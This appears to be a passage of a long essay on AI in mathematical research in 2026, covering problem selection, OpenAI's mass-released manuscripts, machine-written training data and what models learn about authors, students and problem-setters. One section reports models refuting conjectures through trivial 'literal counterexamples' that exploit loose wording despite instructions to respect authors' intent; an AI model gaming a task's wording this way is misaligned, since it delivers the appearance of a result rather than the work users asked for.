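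To separate the two explanations, researchers could have models A and B write conjectures, then have both models and a group of mathematicians choose between the same pairs, each with one conjecture from A and one from B. Suppose the mathematicians are evenly split, but A chooses its own conjectures 65% of the time and B does the same. The extra 15 points would be self-preference. If both models chose A's conjectures 65% of the time while the mathematicians leaned towards B's, the models would share a taste that the mathematicians don't have.

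Later human work can be used to test a system's output without a judge. Gangloff describes COMPOSE, a system by Busbib and Werman (2026) that generates theorems future papers might state and then compares them with papers posted later. A match shows that the system anticipated what mathematicians chose to write, but the test rewards following the field's current direction and would miss a good idea that nobody else had. Bryan Birch, of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, has proposed a more demanding standard for discoveries made with machines. According to *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), one of his conditions is that a discovery should be important enough "to spark new research". A language model can guess whether a conjecture will do that, but nobody can know until mathematicians start working on it.

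## What AI systems and their users chose to work on in 2026

At least one AI result from 2026 meets Birch's condition that a discovery should spark new research. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which says that among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than *n*. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians solved other important problems with related techniques within a few days, and substantially improved the result within weeks. The question came from Erdős rather than the model, and OpenAI found the disproof while evaluating the model.

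### Who chose the targets and the methods

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection" and says a criterion was that nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite permutations cannot approximate. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, judged from talks he had attended that whether such groups exist was one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory. Mathematicians give a problem that kind of reputation, so OpenAI was relying on their taste when it picked its targets.

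The models had more influence on the methods. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI's model used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the question before. OpenAI says that its system also generated the arguments behind the August results, and that people helped turn them into manuscripts. However, Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that researchers in the field said that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. If so, people supplied some of the methods too.

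In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, with the company's model Claude. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead of him near the end. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus.

None of these systems seems to have posed the question it answered. The nearest exception is Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that worked through 700 open Erdős problems early in the year. After solving one of them, it led a generalisation that became a research paper. Generalising a solved problem is a modest but real way of setting a question. People did most of the work of extending the unit distance result. OpenAI lists five follow-up papers, all by named mathematicians, including one that disproves a conjecture about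 sums and products of real numbers.

People seem to have chosen some problems more for their fame than because specialists most wanted them solved. In July, Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a counterexample in three dimensions, but Liu writes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. In September, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. Liu expects the version without a force to be much harder and considers it more interesting. But people may have announced these results because they were the ones within reach.

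Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, contrasts two models of progress. In the "checklist model", mathematics advances when someone settles a problem that people have designated as major. In the other, mathematics is open-ended, and people keep renegotiating its purpose. The year's famous results closely fit the checklist model.

### How many problems they tried

On the day of the August announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success. Ten solutions could mean a success rate of 50% on 20 problems or 2% on 500. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), later repeated a blog rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives the need for a "denominator" as one reason to test models on a fixed list of open problems.

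In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and it claimed progress on 372 of them (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026).

Two studies used problems that nobody had picked for their importance. Jenne and colleagues chose 200 recent arXiv papers at random and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200, a stronger version tried the ones it left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried the rest. The median attempt cost less than $2 at every stage. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Fresh copies of the same models accepted 84% of these results, but no expert checked them.

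Adamczewski ran models on the 492 conjectures about integer sequences in OEIS Open, which Gemini had selected partly because they looked suitable for automated proof. Each model could spend up to $50 on a conjecture and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, or 30%, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5 and 22% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On a random subset of 100 with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 settled 44. The success rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

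| Problems | Tried | Resolved | Rate | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems (Aletheia) | 700 | 4 | 0.6% | Human experts and AI |
| OpenAI, August (rumoured total) | about 500 | 10 | 2% | Lean |
| OpenAI, October (full or partial) | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% | Lean for 42% |
| OEIS Open | 492 | 147 | 30% | Lean |
| Random arXiv conjectures | 200 | 105 | 53% | Same model |

The models did best on the conjectures that people had probably worked on least, though the table can't isolate the effect of the problems because the systems, budgets and standards of proof all differ. Famous problems have survived many attempts, but Jenne and colleagues point out that papers also contain conjectures nobody has tried to prove. Adamczewski likewise expects that most of the OEIS conjectures have had little attention.

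The announced results therefore reflect two selections by OpenAI, which first chose important problems and then published the successes. If every problem on a list is important, every solution will be important too, even if the model can't distinguish important problems from unimportant ones. To test a model's taste, OpenAI could have given it the 4,000 problems and enough computing time for only 400. Mathematicians could then have compared the problems it chose with the ones they would have chosen.

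### What the models did with ordinary conjectures

Jenne and colleagues told the first model to interpret each conjecture "in the spirit that the authors intended", but some of its counterexamples plainly did not follow this instruction. It refuted one number theory conjecture with the trivial group, which has a single element. For another conjecture, a model offered a graph with one point and no links and labelled it a "literal counterexample". Model reviewers judged that a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two rounds exploited imprecise wording.

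Many answers included a paragraph explaining that the example refuted the conjecture exactly as stated, followed by changes that would rule the example out. Jenne and colleagues suspect that in some cases the amended version was what the authors had meant. These paragraphs suggest that the models could often infer something of what the authors wanted, but they didn't go on to attack the more interesting statement. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they required a verdict of proof, counterexample or unresolved. A fourth option, "false as worded, and here is my work on the repaired version", would show whether the models could tell which problem was worth solving.

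Choosing a good problem depends partly on predicting which ones are within reach, and a model did this a little better than chance. Before the solvers started, it scored how likely each conjecture was to be solved soon. The conjectures that the solvers later proved had an average score of 0.34, compared with 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved, and the two groups' scores overlapped a lot. The data set also includes a model's ratings of how interesting each conjecture is. Comparing these ratings with the opinions of the people who posed the conjectures would be a simple test of taste.

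Of the solvers' 410 answers across the three rounds, 340 introduced no definition of their own. This is only weak evidence of poor taste, since most proofs of a given statement don't need a new definition.

Adamczewski's scoring for OEIS Open gives no credit for proving that an obscure conjecture implies a famous open problem such as the Collatz conjecture. Mathematicians would often accept such a proof as the final result on the obscure conjecture. A model that is excellent at seeing how problems are related could therefore score no better than one that is not.

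### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts about the 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of these problems and special cases for another 27%. The full solutions would cover about 6% of the 4,000 problems. The paper also mentions a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, so the rate can evidently vary widely between sets of problems.

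AI systems and their users chose well-known human questions. A catalogue by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, includes the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate hard optimisation problems. It also lists a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours.

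*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. This suggests that people gave little guidance along the way. But a prompt can suggest a method as well as a problem, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. For the other 362, outsiders can't tell whether the model chose its own approach.

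The release also changes how two of Gowers's observations look. In an August post that he expected to date quickly, he argued that if language models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would already have produced much more of a flood of results. Something like a flood came eight weeks later, though it doesn't show that models had become better at every aspect. He also noted that the most famous AI solutions were almost all counterexamples. Leech and colleagues classify only 21% of the October results that way, compared with 56% of the solutions proposed for the random conjectures. The categories may not match exactly because, as Gowers explains, it is not always obvious what counts as a counterexample.

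OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had broken an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking agent he helped to develop, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics, and the errors are weak evidence about taste. It is more relevant that OpenAI posted all the results together, because a mathematician with hundreds of new results would have to decide which to write up carefully and which to leave out. Leech and colleagues estimate that 90 of the problems are among the 500 most important open ones, but AI systems compiled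 that ranking.

The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians founded in September, objected the next day that mathematicians had not asked for this work. It called the mass release a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI. The Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (金融界, 2026) covers the statement and says that the Fields medallist Terence Tao reposted it. Mathematicians had published the problems, presumably because they wanted answers, but they had not asked a company to settle hundreds of them in one week.

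### The claim that models show research taste

In autumn 2026, some people made the stronger claim that laboratory models were beginning to show "research taste" in mathematics. The earliest public record of this claim seems to be a Mastodon post of 23 October, in which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an essay from mid-October. The essay predicts that OpenAI will let an internal model called "Bel" work on one problem from a mathematician's research area, and will then say that the model can find and exhaust all the related problems in that mathematician's research programme.

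This is somebody else's forecast of an announcement, and no laboratory seems to have published the demonstration. Even if one did, a person would still have chosen the starting problem and built the programme around it. The result would also depend on where the related problems came from. A model that collected them from the open questions at the end of the mathematician's papers would be doing a literature search. For a better test, the mathematician could privately write down in advance the next ten questions worth asking, along with ten that look similar but lead nowhere. A model with taste should propose some of the first list and avoid the second.

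### Ability and authority

Mathematicians who discuss whether AI can choose problems are often answering different questions. Some address whether a model could choose well, which experiments can settle, while others address who has the right to choose.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that people will still have to formulate and prioritise questions even if AI becomes so strong at research that human participation makes little difference. They concede that AI may eventually become better at this too. But they also see mathematics as a part of human culture that needs people to interpret and communicate it, so their case for mathematicians doesn't depend on people outperforming AI.

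Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, finds that AI-written proofs very often dwell on trivialities and cover the newest and most interesting parts too briefly, or even obscure them. This is some direct evidence of poor judgment, because deciding what to emphasise takes taste. A model that writes this way either can't identify what is interesting or doesn't use that ability. Tao, writing in August, expected considerable improvement.

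In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), an essay published on Tao's blog, Henry Cohn argues that academic mathematics aims at understanding, and that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. If he is right, proofs that nobody understands would gradually make mathematicians worse at choosing questions, even if every proof were correct. Machines would then be left to do more of the choosing, but that would not be evidence that they were good at it.

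In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the theoretical computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that mathematicians used to judge much of a result's importance by whether it solved a notoriously hard problem. Now that machines can solve such problems on demand, he says, the community has to decide openly what it values. He doesn't consider this moving the goalposts, just as nobody would accuse appraisers of doing so if alchemy made gold lose its value. He insists that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", though he would use AI to help explore and evaluate questions.

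Evidence about what models can do can't refute Braverman's view, because the view isn't a prediction about their abilities. An AI judge that predicted every editor's decision still wouldn't have the authority to make those decisions, just as a pollster who forecasts every election perfectly doesn't get to pick the winner. Braverman's view does assume that importance is something people assign. If importance lies partly in the mathematics, as Gowers has argued, a machine could identify a neglected theorem as important before the community does, though people would still have to decide whether to spend their time on it.

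Authority can also shift without anyone granting it. When OpenAI drew up its list of 4,000 problems, it decided which questions would receive a huge amount of machine effort, and it didn't need approval from any mathematical body. It did consult an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release the results. In September, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration about the conflict between AI companies' aims and those of mathematicians. Tao (2026) published it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

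In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford opposes leaving problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. He wants to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. Braverman could accept this as one community member's view of what matters, but someone who values the slow human search for a proof would judge the October release very differently.

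### Machine-written mathematics as training data

These results are now entering the record that later models will learn from. In August, Tom (*Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, 2026) told contributors to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) that one of them had begun adding machine proofs to its entries. If models' choices differ from people's, each generation of models could pass some of the difference on to the next.

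A simple calculation shows when this would matter. Suppose that people devote a share *p* of their papers to some type of result, that a fraction *f* of the training text is machine-written, and that each model writes this type *b* percentage points more often than the text it learned from. If people's own habits stay the same, the share in the training text settles at

p + f·b / (1 − f)

With *p* at 20% and *b* at 2 points, the share settles at 20.2% if a tenth of the text is machine-written, 22% if half is, and 38% if nine tenths is. A small bias does little harm while people write most of the text, but its effect becomes large once they don't.

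Among papers, *f* is probably still small, because people wrote nearly all of the existing literature. Formal mathematics could change much faster. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean, and AI-written Lean already differs measurably from Mathlib in how it uses intermediate claims. Nobody seems to have measured whether this changes later models' taste. Researchers could test this by training two models on corpora that differ only in whether they include machine-written mathematics, then asking both to predict which theorems human authors put in their introductions.

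Tao describes a slow process in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, find the right proof and absorb it into textbooks, and he notes that this process produced AI's training data. He worries that if machine proofs pile up faster than people can digest them, more of the record will consist of results that nobody has sorted. He is also concerned that polished machine prose removes clues to where the author struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma.

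People may also change what they publish. In a passage that Willison quoted in September, Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising research directions. If they keep their conjectures private, later models will have less human judgment to learn from, even if AI systems produce more mathematics.

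## What a model can learn about people from mathematical text

The apologetic remarks and unusually careful lemmas that Tao wants to keep are partly clues about people, because they show where an author had trouble. Mathematical writing also reflects its readers, since authors have to guess what readers will find hard. Problems reflect the people who set them. A model might learn to use all of this, or it might learn little more than which names go with which topics.

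### Authors

A footnote on the first page of Frieder and colleagues' paper credits "J.L. and T.G. for the motivated proof section". The initials match Jacob Loader and Timothy Gowers in the author list. Other papers thank a colleague for a key idea, or settle priority by stating that two groups found a result independently. Papers also increasingly acknowledge AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

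Models can often identify a paper's author when the name is missing. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on arXiv papers by 2,070 prolific authors. The classifier used each paper's words and the surnames in its reference list, and it identified an author of 73% of the papers. It was up to 25 percentage points more accurate when authors cited their own work. The method discarded equations, so it identified authors without using most of their mathematics.

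General models can now identify a text's author without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named a co-author of 46% of 120 sampled papers on language processing, all posted after its training data ended. It was right about 72% of the papers that cited their authors' own work and 42% of the others, though the percentages imply that the first group had only 18 papers. It also named the reviewer of 55% of about 15,000 confidential reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviewers' names had never been public, so the model must have recognised them from their other writing.

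Part of a model's ability to identify who wrote a paper comes from knowing who works on what. Desai and colleagues took 34 papers that a detector had classed as human-written and gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords for each. They asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher working on the problem. It named a co-author for 12% of the papers from the keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When it had the full text and was asked who wrote the paper, it was right 76% of the time. This last test changed the question as well as the amount of text, so the 23-point increase doesn't measure the effect of writing style alone. But a model that can name a co-author for about half the papers from their titles and abstracts must know the field in detail.

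Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave language models titles and abstracts from several sciences, with five candidate authors for each paper. The older model Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers did so only 11% of the time on a set of machine-learning papers, well below the 20% expected from guessing, so they are a poor baseline. They may have favoured the best-known names, or the scoring may have counted ties against them.

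Gloire and Mitra also measured how often the author was in the smallest group of candidates that together received at least half of the model's total confidence. The last column below shows how often a random group of the same average size would include the author, which is the average group size divided by five.

| Source of the other four candidates | Average group size | Group includes author | Random group |
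|---|---|---|---|
| Authors from unrelated fields | 1.82 | 84.1% | 36.4% |
| Similar researchers, from Semantic Scholar | 1.95 | 61.6% | 39.0% |
| Similar researchers, from OpenAlex | 2.78 | 51.5% | 55.6% |

In the last row, where the candidates' research profiles overlapped most, the model's groups were no better than random ones. This does not support Gloire and Mitra's conclusion that authors have a "conceptual signature" that distinguishes them even from close colleagues. The model seems to have relied mostly on matching topics to people. Current models may do better, since Desai and colleagues found large improvements from one generation to the next.

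None of these tests focused on mathematics. Mathematicians may be easier to identify because some specialities contain only a few people, or harder because the conventional language of proofs leaves less room for style. Recognising a mathematician is also different from knowing what they value. Gangloff detected individual preferences among theorems, but these barely improved predictions about an author's next paper.

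A model is much better at identifying who wrote a text when it has read a lot by or about that person. Desai and colleagues asked models to rate their familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of none of the conference reviews by people it rated 0, and of 76% of those by people it rated 3. A mathematician with forty papers and a blog is therefore much easier to identify than a doctoral student with one preprint.

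Models can also use this knowledge to imitate people. Given only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in that user's style. Another copy of the model then tried to name the user from each comment. It recognised at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 users whom the model considered familiar and had identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 users who were neither familiar nor identified. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so they might not fool a person. Still, a profile that supports both recognition and imitation is closer to a representation of a person than a link between a name and a topic.

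### Personal traits

Language can reveal an author's background even when the author isn't named. In one example from Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 correctly identified a reviewer for the journal *Nature Sustainability*. Its explanation cited the reviewer's specialist view of economic growth and wellbeing, British spelling and "faintly non-native syntax". These clues are reasonable, but the model may not have used them to identify the reviewer.

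Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, looked inside models for a representation of expertise. They took about 30 questions from each of several subjects and produced correct answers in different styles, from that of a professor to that of a high-school student. No answer mentioned its supposed author's status. They then calculated

v = (average internal state for professor style) − (average internal state for student style)

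Subtracting v from the model's internal state made it less likely to follow a wrong hint from someone labelled an expert. The model's representation of expert-sounding prose therefore overlaps with its response to the label. But the answers were written to fit the styles, and real mathematicians differ less neatly. Confidence and technical vocabulary also varied with the style, so v may represent those features as much as a kind of person.

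### Reputation

Information about authors matters more if it changes how a model judges their work. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten articles from a leading scientific journal, including one in applied mathematics. The researchers gave each article to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini many times, under invented names with affiliations at Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious public universities nearby. They collected 402,500 responses.

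In the physical, biological and social sciences, the same work received lower quality scores when it appeared to come from a less prestigious university. Effects on recommendations to reject were smaller, and most were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Showing the model any author information lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. That comparison relies on only 500 anonymous responses to each question, against 80,000 with names. The responses also covered only a few articles, and one article is little evidence about mathematics.

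Howell and colleagues also had a model invent CVs for the same fictional authors. Compared with national figures, the CVs exaggerated some differences linked to prestige and reversed the relationship between prestige and tenure. The model had evidently learned a partly false stereotype of academic careers.

*Justice in Judgment* (2025) lists several other studies that found a preference for elite institutions or well-known authors, but it also cites evidence that the effect can be weak or absent, especially in open-source models.

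Reputation also affects what models cite. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined the real papers among the references suggested by ten models. The median for GPT-5-nano was 1,132 citations, and the lowest median for any model was 359. The typical paper in the four fields studied had between 50 and 100. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes earlier work with similar findings, in which models also favoured prestigious venues and short titles but showed weaker biases about gender and country.

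A model could produce this pattern without valuing reputation, because other papers mention a famous article hundreds of times, which makes its title easier to recall. Names also don't explain everything. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* found that models shared a preference for certain papers even when they were given only anonymous abstracts.

Some developers ask models to judge reputation directly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics. It includes an instruction for a model to keep a paper only if at least one author has a solid publication record in the field or is a doctoral student in it. If the model can't confirm any author's expertise, it must reject the paper. This is a sensible defence against worthless papers, but it puts unfamiliar authors at a disadvantage.

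### Authority

Models also respond to the status of someone who suggests an answer. Mammen and colleagues added one line to algebra questions, saying that a high-school student, undergraduate, graduate student or professor thought a particular answer was right. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning answered 36% correctly without a hint. A wrong hint lowered the model's accuracy by 8 points when attributed to a high-school student and by 17 when attributed to a professor.

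Trusting the professor is reasonable for someone who can't do the problem. Mammen and colleagues recorded each model's preferred option without letting it work through the algebra, and no model scored above 36% unaided. A few models improved when the hint was wrong, which suggests the format had already confused them.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) avoids part of this problem by counting only questions that a model first answered correctly. In seven of eight models, a note from a "verified source" supporting a wrong answer overturned 45% to 88% of those correct answers. Intervening inside a model also reduced its deference to sources more than its tendency to agree with the user, so the two tendencies are at least partly separate.

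These experiments show that authority can sway a model, but they don't test whether the model understands how authority sways people. To test that, researchers could ask a model how many students would change a correct answer after hearing from a professor, and compare its estimate with what students do.

### Readers

Careful textbooks that give Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes warn students that the product of the listed primes, plus one, need not itself be prime. For example,

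2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509

Dividing this number by any prime on the original list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of its prime factors are on the list. Many books also leave this step to the reader. The author warns about a mistake they expect readers to make and omits a step they think readers can work out alone.

Predictable mistakes are best documented in school mathematics. A student who writes ½ + ⅓ = ⅖ has probably added the numerators and the denominators, and will make similar mistakes on other problems. In *MalruleLib*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) turned 101 such misconceptions from the education literature into small programs. They showed a model one mistake and asked it to predict the same student's answer to another problem.

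In one example, a student evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13, apparently by taking the square root of each term separately. The next question asks for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The correct answer is √73, or about 8.54, but the same mistake would give 11. Nine models solved 66% of problems, but predicted the student's answer only 40% of the time when the new problem had a different form. The table gives the results for three of the larger models.

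| Task | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-80B-Think | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 65.0% | 70.1% | 70.4% |
| Predict the student's answer from one mistake | 56.9% | 56.4% | 34.6% |
| Predict it from a description of the misconception | 48.8% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Describing the misconception helped only one of the three. Much of the difficulty may therefore be in following a wrong procedure faithfully, which conflicts with a model's training to get answers right. Showing the nine models the student's working as well as the answer improved their results by 3 to 15 points.

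The students in this test were programs that made the same mistake every time, whereas real students are less consistent. The test therefore measures little about a model's understanding of a student beyond whether it can infer and follow a faulty rule. The models were also fairly small by current standards, and stronger ones may have closed some of the gap.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compares language models' wrong answers with those of real students on 3,202 multiple-choice questions, 807 of them in mathematics. When a model chose a wrong option, it chose the students' most common wrong answer about half the time, and up to 59% of the time for the larger models, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three wrong options. The probabilities that larger models assigned to the wrong options also correlated with how often students chose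 them, at 0.28 to 0.37. The correlation fell below 0.2 when the researchers computed probabilities for the text of each answer instead of its letter.

This is evidence that models and students tend to make some of the same errors. A model could share an error without being able to predict it in others, just as a student can fall for a trick question without knowing that most of the class did too. An excellent solver might also know exactly who would make a mistake without ever making it. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is a better test of prediction, and the one by Liu and colleagues has better data about people. A combined experiment would give a model a real student's past answers and ask it to predict the next one.

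A model has to make different predictions about expert readers, because they are more likely to complain about a proof that explains too much. Tao has observed that AI-written proofs dwell on trivialities, which suggests that models either predict expert readers badly or don't use their predictions when they write.

### Problem-setters

A common exercise is to prove that if p is a prime greater than 3, then p² − 1 is divisible by 24. Exercise writers rarely include a condition for no reason, so a solver can expect the proof to use the fact that neither 2 nor 3 divides p, and it does. Since p is odd, p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one is a multiple of 4 and their product, p² − 1, is a multiple of 8. One of p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it can't be p, so p² − 1 is also a multiple of 3.

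Guessing a problem setter's intentions from the stated conditions can mislead a solver. Take the problem of proving that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p greater than 3. The proof uses only the fact that p is not divisible by 2 or 3, so the result also holds for 25, which is not prime (25² − 1 = 26 × 24). A solver who insisted on using the full definition of "prime" would look for a proof that doesn't exist.

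The form of the answer is another clue. If the answer must be a whole number and a rough calculation gives 41.98, it is probably 42, and the solver can skip the proof. Epoch AI tried to prevent this in its FrontierMath benchmark, with mixed success. In a comment on the blog post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a contributor wrote that the problems varied greatly in how guessable they were. He had treated resistance to guessing as critical, while another contributor had not fully understood this requirement.

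The same discussion includes a possible case of models working out what a problem setter meant. One of the contributor's problems, about Artin's conjecture on primitive roots, contained a formula that made no sense as printed. The post's author, a former olympiad medallist, could not work out the intended formula. The contributor had heard that models tried approaches that gave approximately correct answers, and concluded that they had basically understood his intention. This evidence is second-hand and concerns a single problem. Artin's conjecture is also well known, so the models may have used the standard version without inferring what the setter meant.

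By contrast, models often refuted the literal wording of the random conjectures that Jenne and colleagues collected, despite instructions to respect the authors' intentions. Those models had an incentive to find a quick counterexample, whereas a solver facing a meaningless formula has to repair it first. A model may be able to infer an intention and still ignore it when the literal reading is easier.

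Newer benchmarks offer other clues to their answers. MathArena's instructions for writing research-level questions, printed in *Beyond Benchmarks*, require that the answer follow directly and unambiguously from a paper's abstract. A solver that knew this could favour answers neat enough to appear in an abstract, such as a short formula or a surprising exact value.

Researchers could measure this kind of guessing by adding a pointless condition to ordinary problems, such as "suppose also that n is even". A model that expects every condition to matter will probably waste effort on it or produce a proof that uses it unnecessarily. Researchers could also put one misprint in each problem and ask the model for the intended version. Obscure problems would work best, because the model couldn't recall the correct statement.

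### Professional habits, deception and fear

Most of what a model can learn about people from mathematical text concerns a profession's habits: who works on what, whose approval counts, which steps students get wrong and why a condition appears in a problem. Mathematical text is full of these habits, but deception, persuasion and fear appear in it much less evenly.

Mathematics includes a good deal about deception in the abstract. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, some characters always lie. In theoretical computer science, an interactive proof involves a prover who tries to convince a verifier, and the definition has to allow for a prover who cheats. A typical requirement is that whenever a statement x is false, every possible prover P satisfies

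Pr(the verifier accepts x after talking to P) ≤ ⅓

A model trained on such definitions could learn that one party may gain by deceiving another, but it would not learn which lies people tend to believe or how a liar behaves under questioning.

The mathematical theory of persuasion includes a usable method for manipulating a rational listener without lying, and it needs only elementary probability. In a standard example, a judge knows that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and can choose the investigation, but must report its result honestly. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. Half of those flagged are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

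Ordinary papers contain a milder form of persuasion, in which introductions try to convince readers that a problem matters. Smolinsky and colleagues explain that citations help make this case. A paper seldom records whether its introduction convinced anyone, so a model trained only on mathematical text gets little evidence of which attempts worked. Later citations provide some, but they depend on much besides the introduction.

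Fear is largely absent from theorems and proofs, but it appears in letters and histories. Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote in 1829 that he was holding back his work on the foundations of geometry because he feared an outcry. What a model learns about fear from mathematical text may therefore depend on whether its developers include historical and biographical writing in the training data.

### Isolating the effect of mathematical text

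The general models in these experiments learned from the web as well as from mathematics, so they could have picked up the prestige of professors from novels and the mistakes of students from homework forums. Models built for mathematics don't necessarily solve this problem. Llemma, which Frieder and colleagues mention, started from a model that had already learned from other text and was then pretrained further on a mathematical corpus. ZGCM-1 also relied on web data. AlphaGeometry used no web data, but it had no human writing to learn about people from.

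A small experiment with literature suggests a better method. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate GPT-2 model from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. Even a small model trained only on one writer's books can therefore learn measurable information about that writer.

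For mathematics, researchers could train matched models from scratch on different versions of the same papers:

- the complete text, including names, thanks, citations and informal remarks
- the same text with neutral codes in place of names and citations, and without acknowledgements
- only the definitions, statements and proofs, without comments or explanatory prose
- the complete text with the authors' names shuffled between papers

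The shuffled version would show whether a model benefits from correct attributions or only from the presence of names. Removing names takes some care because some mathematical terms contain them. "Noetherian ring" would need a neutral replacement, and the author headers in Mathlib files would have to be removed.

If removing the prose halved the number of tokens, the researchers could train on the same theorems with less text, or add theorems to keep the amount of text the same. They should try both, since the first option also changes the amount of text and the second changes the set of theorems. They would also need enough data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the Mathlib data used for one earlier prover would suit a model with only about 3 million parameters. The arXiv portion of Dolma 3 could support one with nearly 3 billion, though only some of it is mathematics.

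Because such models would never have learned to converse, researchers should test them without conversation, for example by comparing surprisal. After seeing ½ + ⅓ = ⅖, a model that had inferred the student's rule should assign lower surprisal to ¾ + ⅕ = 4/9 than it otherwise would. Other tests could have the model predict which of two lemmas a paper's author wrote next, or which condition a setter is likely to add. For deception, researchers could design a short game in symbols where one player has a reason to send a false message, and have the model predict the message. Using symbols would avoid penalising a model for not knowing words such as "bribe".

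If the model without names did as well as the full model on students' mistakes but worse on authors, names would matter for recognising individuals but not for predicting readers. If the model with only definitions, statements and proofs could still predict students' mistakes, it must have inferred them from something other than explicit warnings. Comparison with a web-trained model of the same size would show how much knowledge about people the mathematical corpus lacks. If all the small models failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because Desai and colleagues found that the ability to recognise authors grows quickly as models improve.

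## Whether a system trained only on mathematics would avoid modelling people

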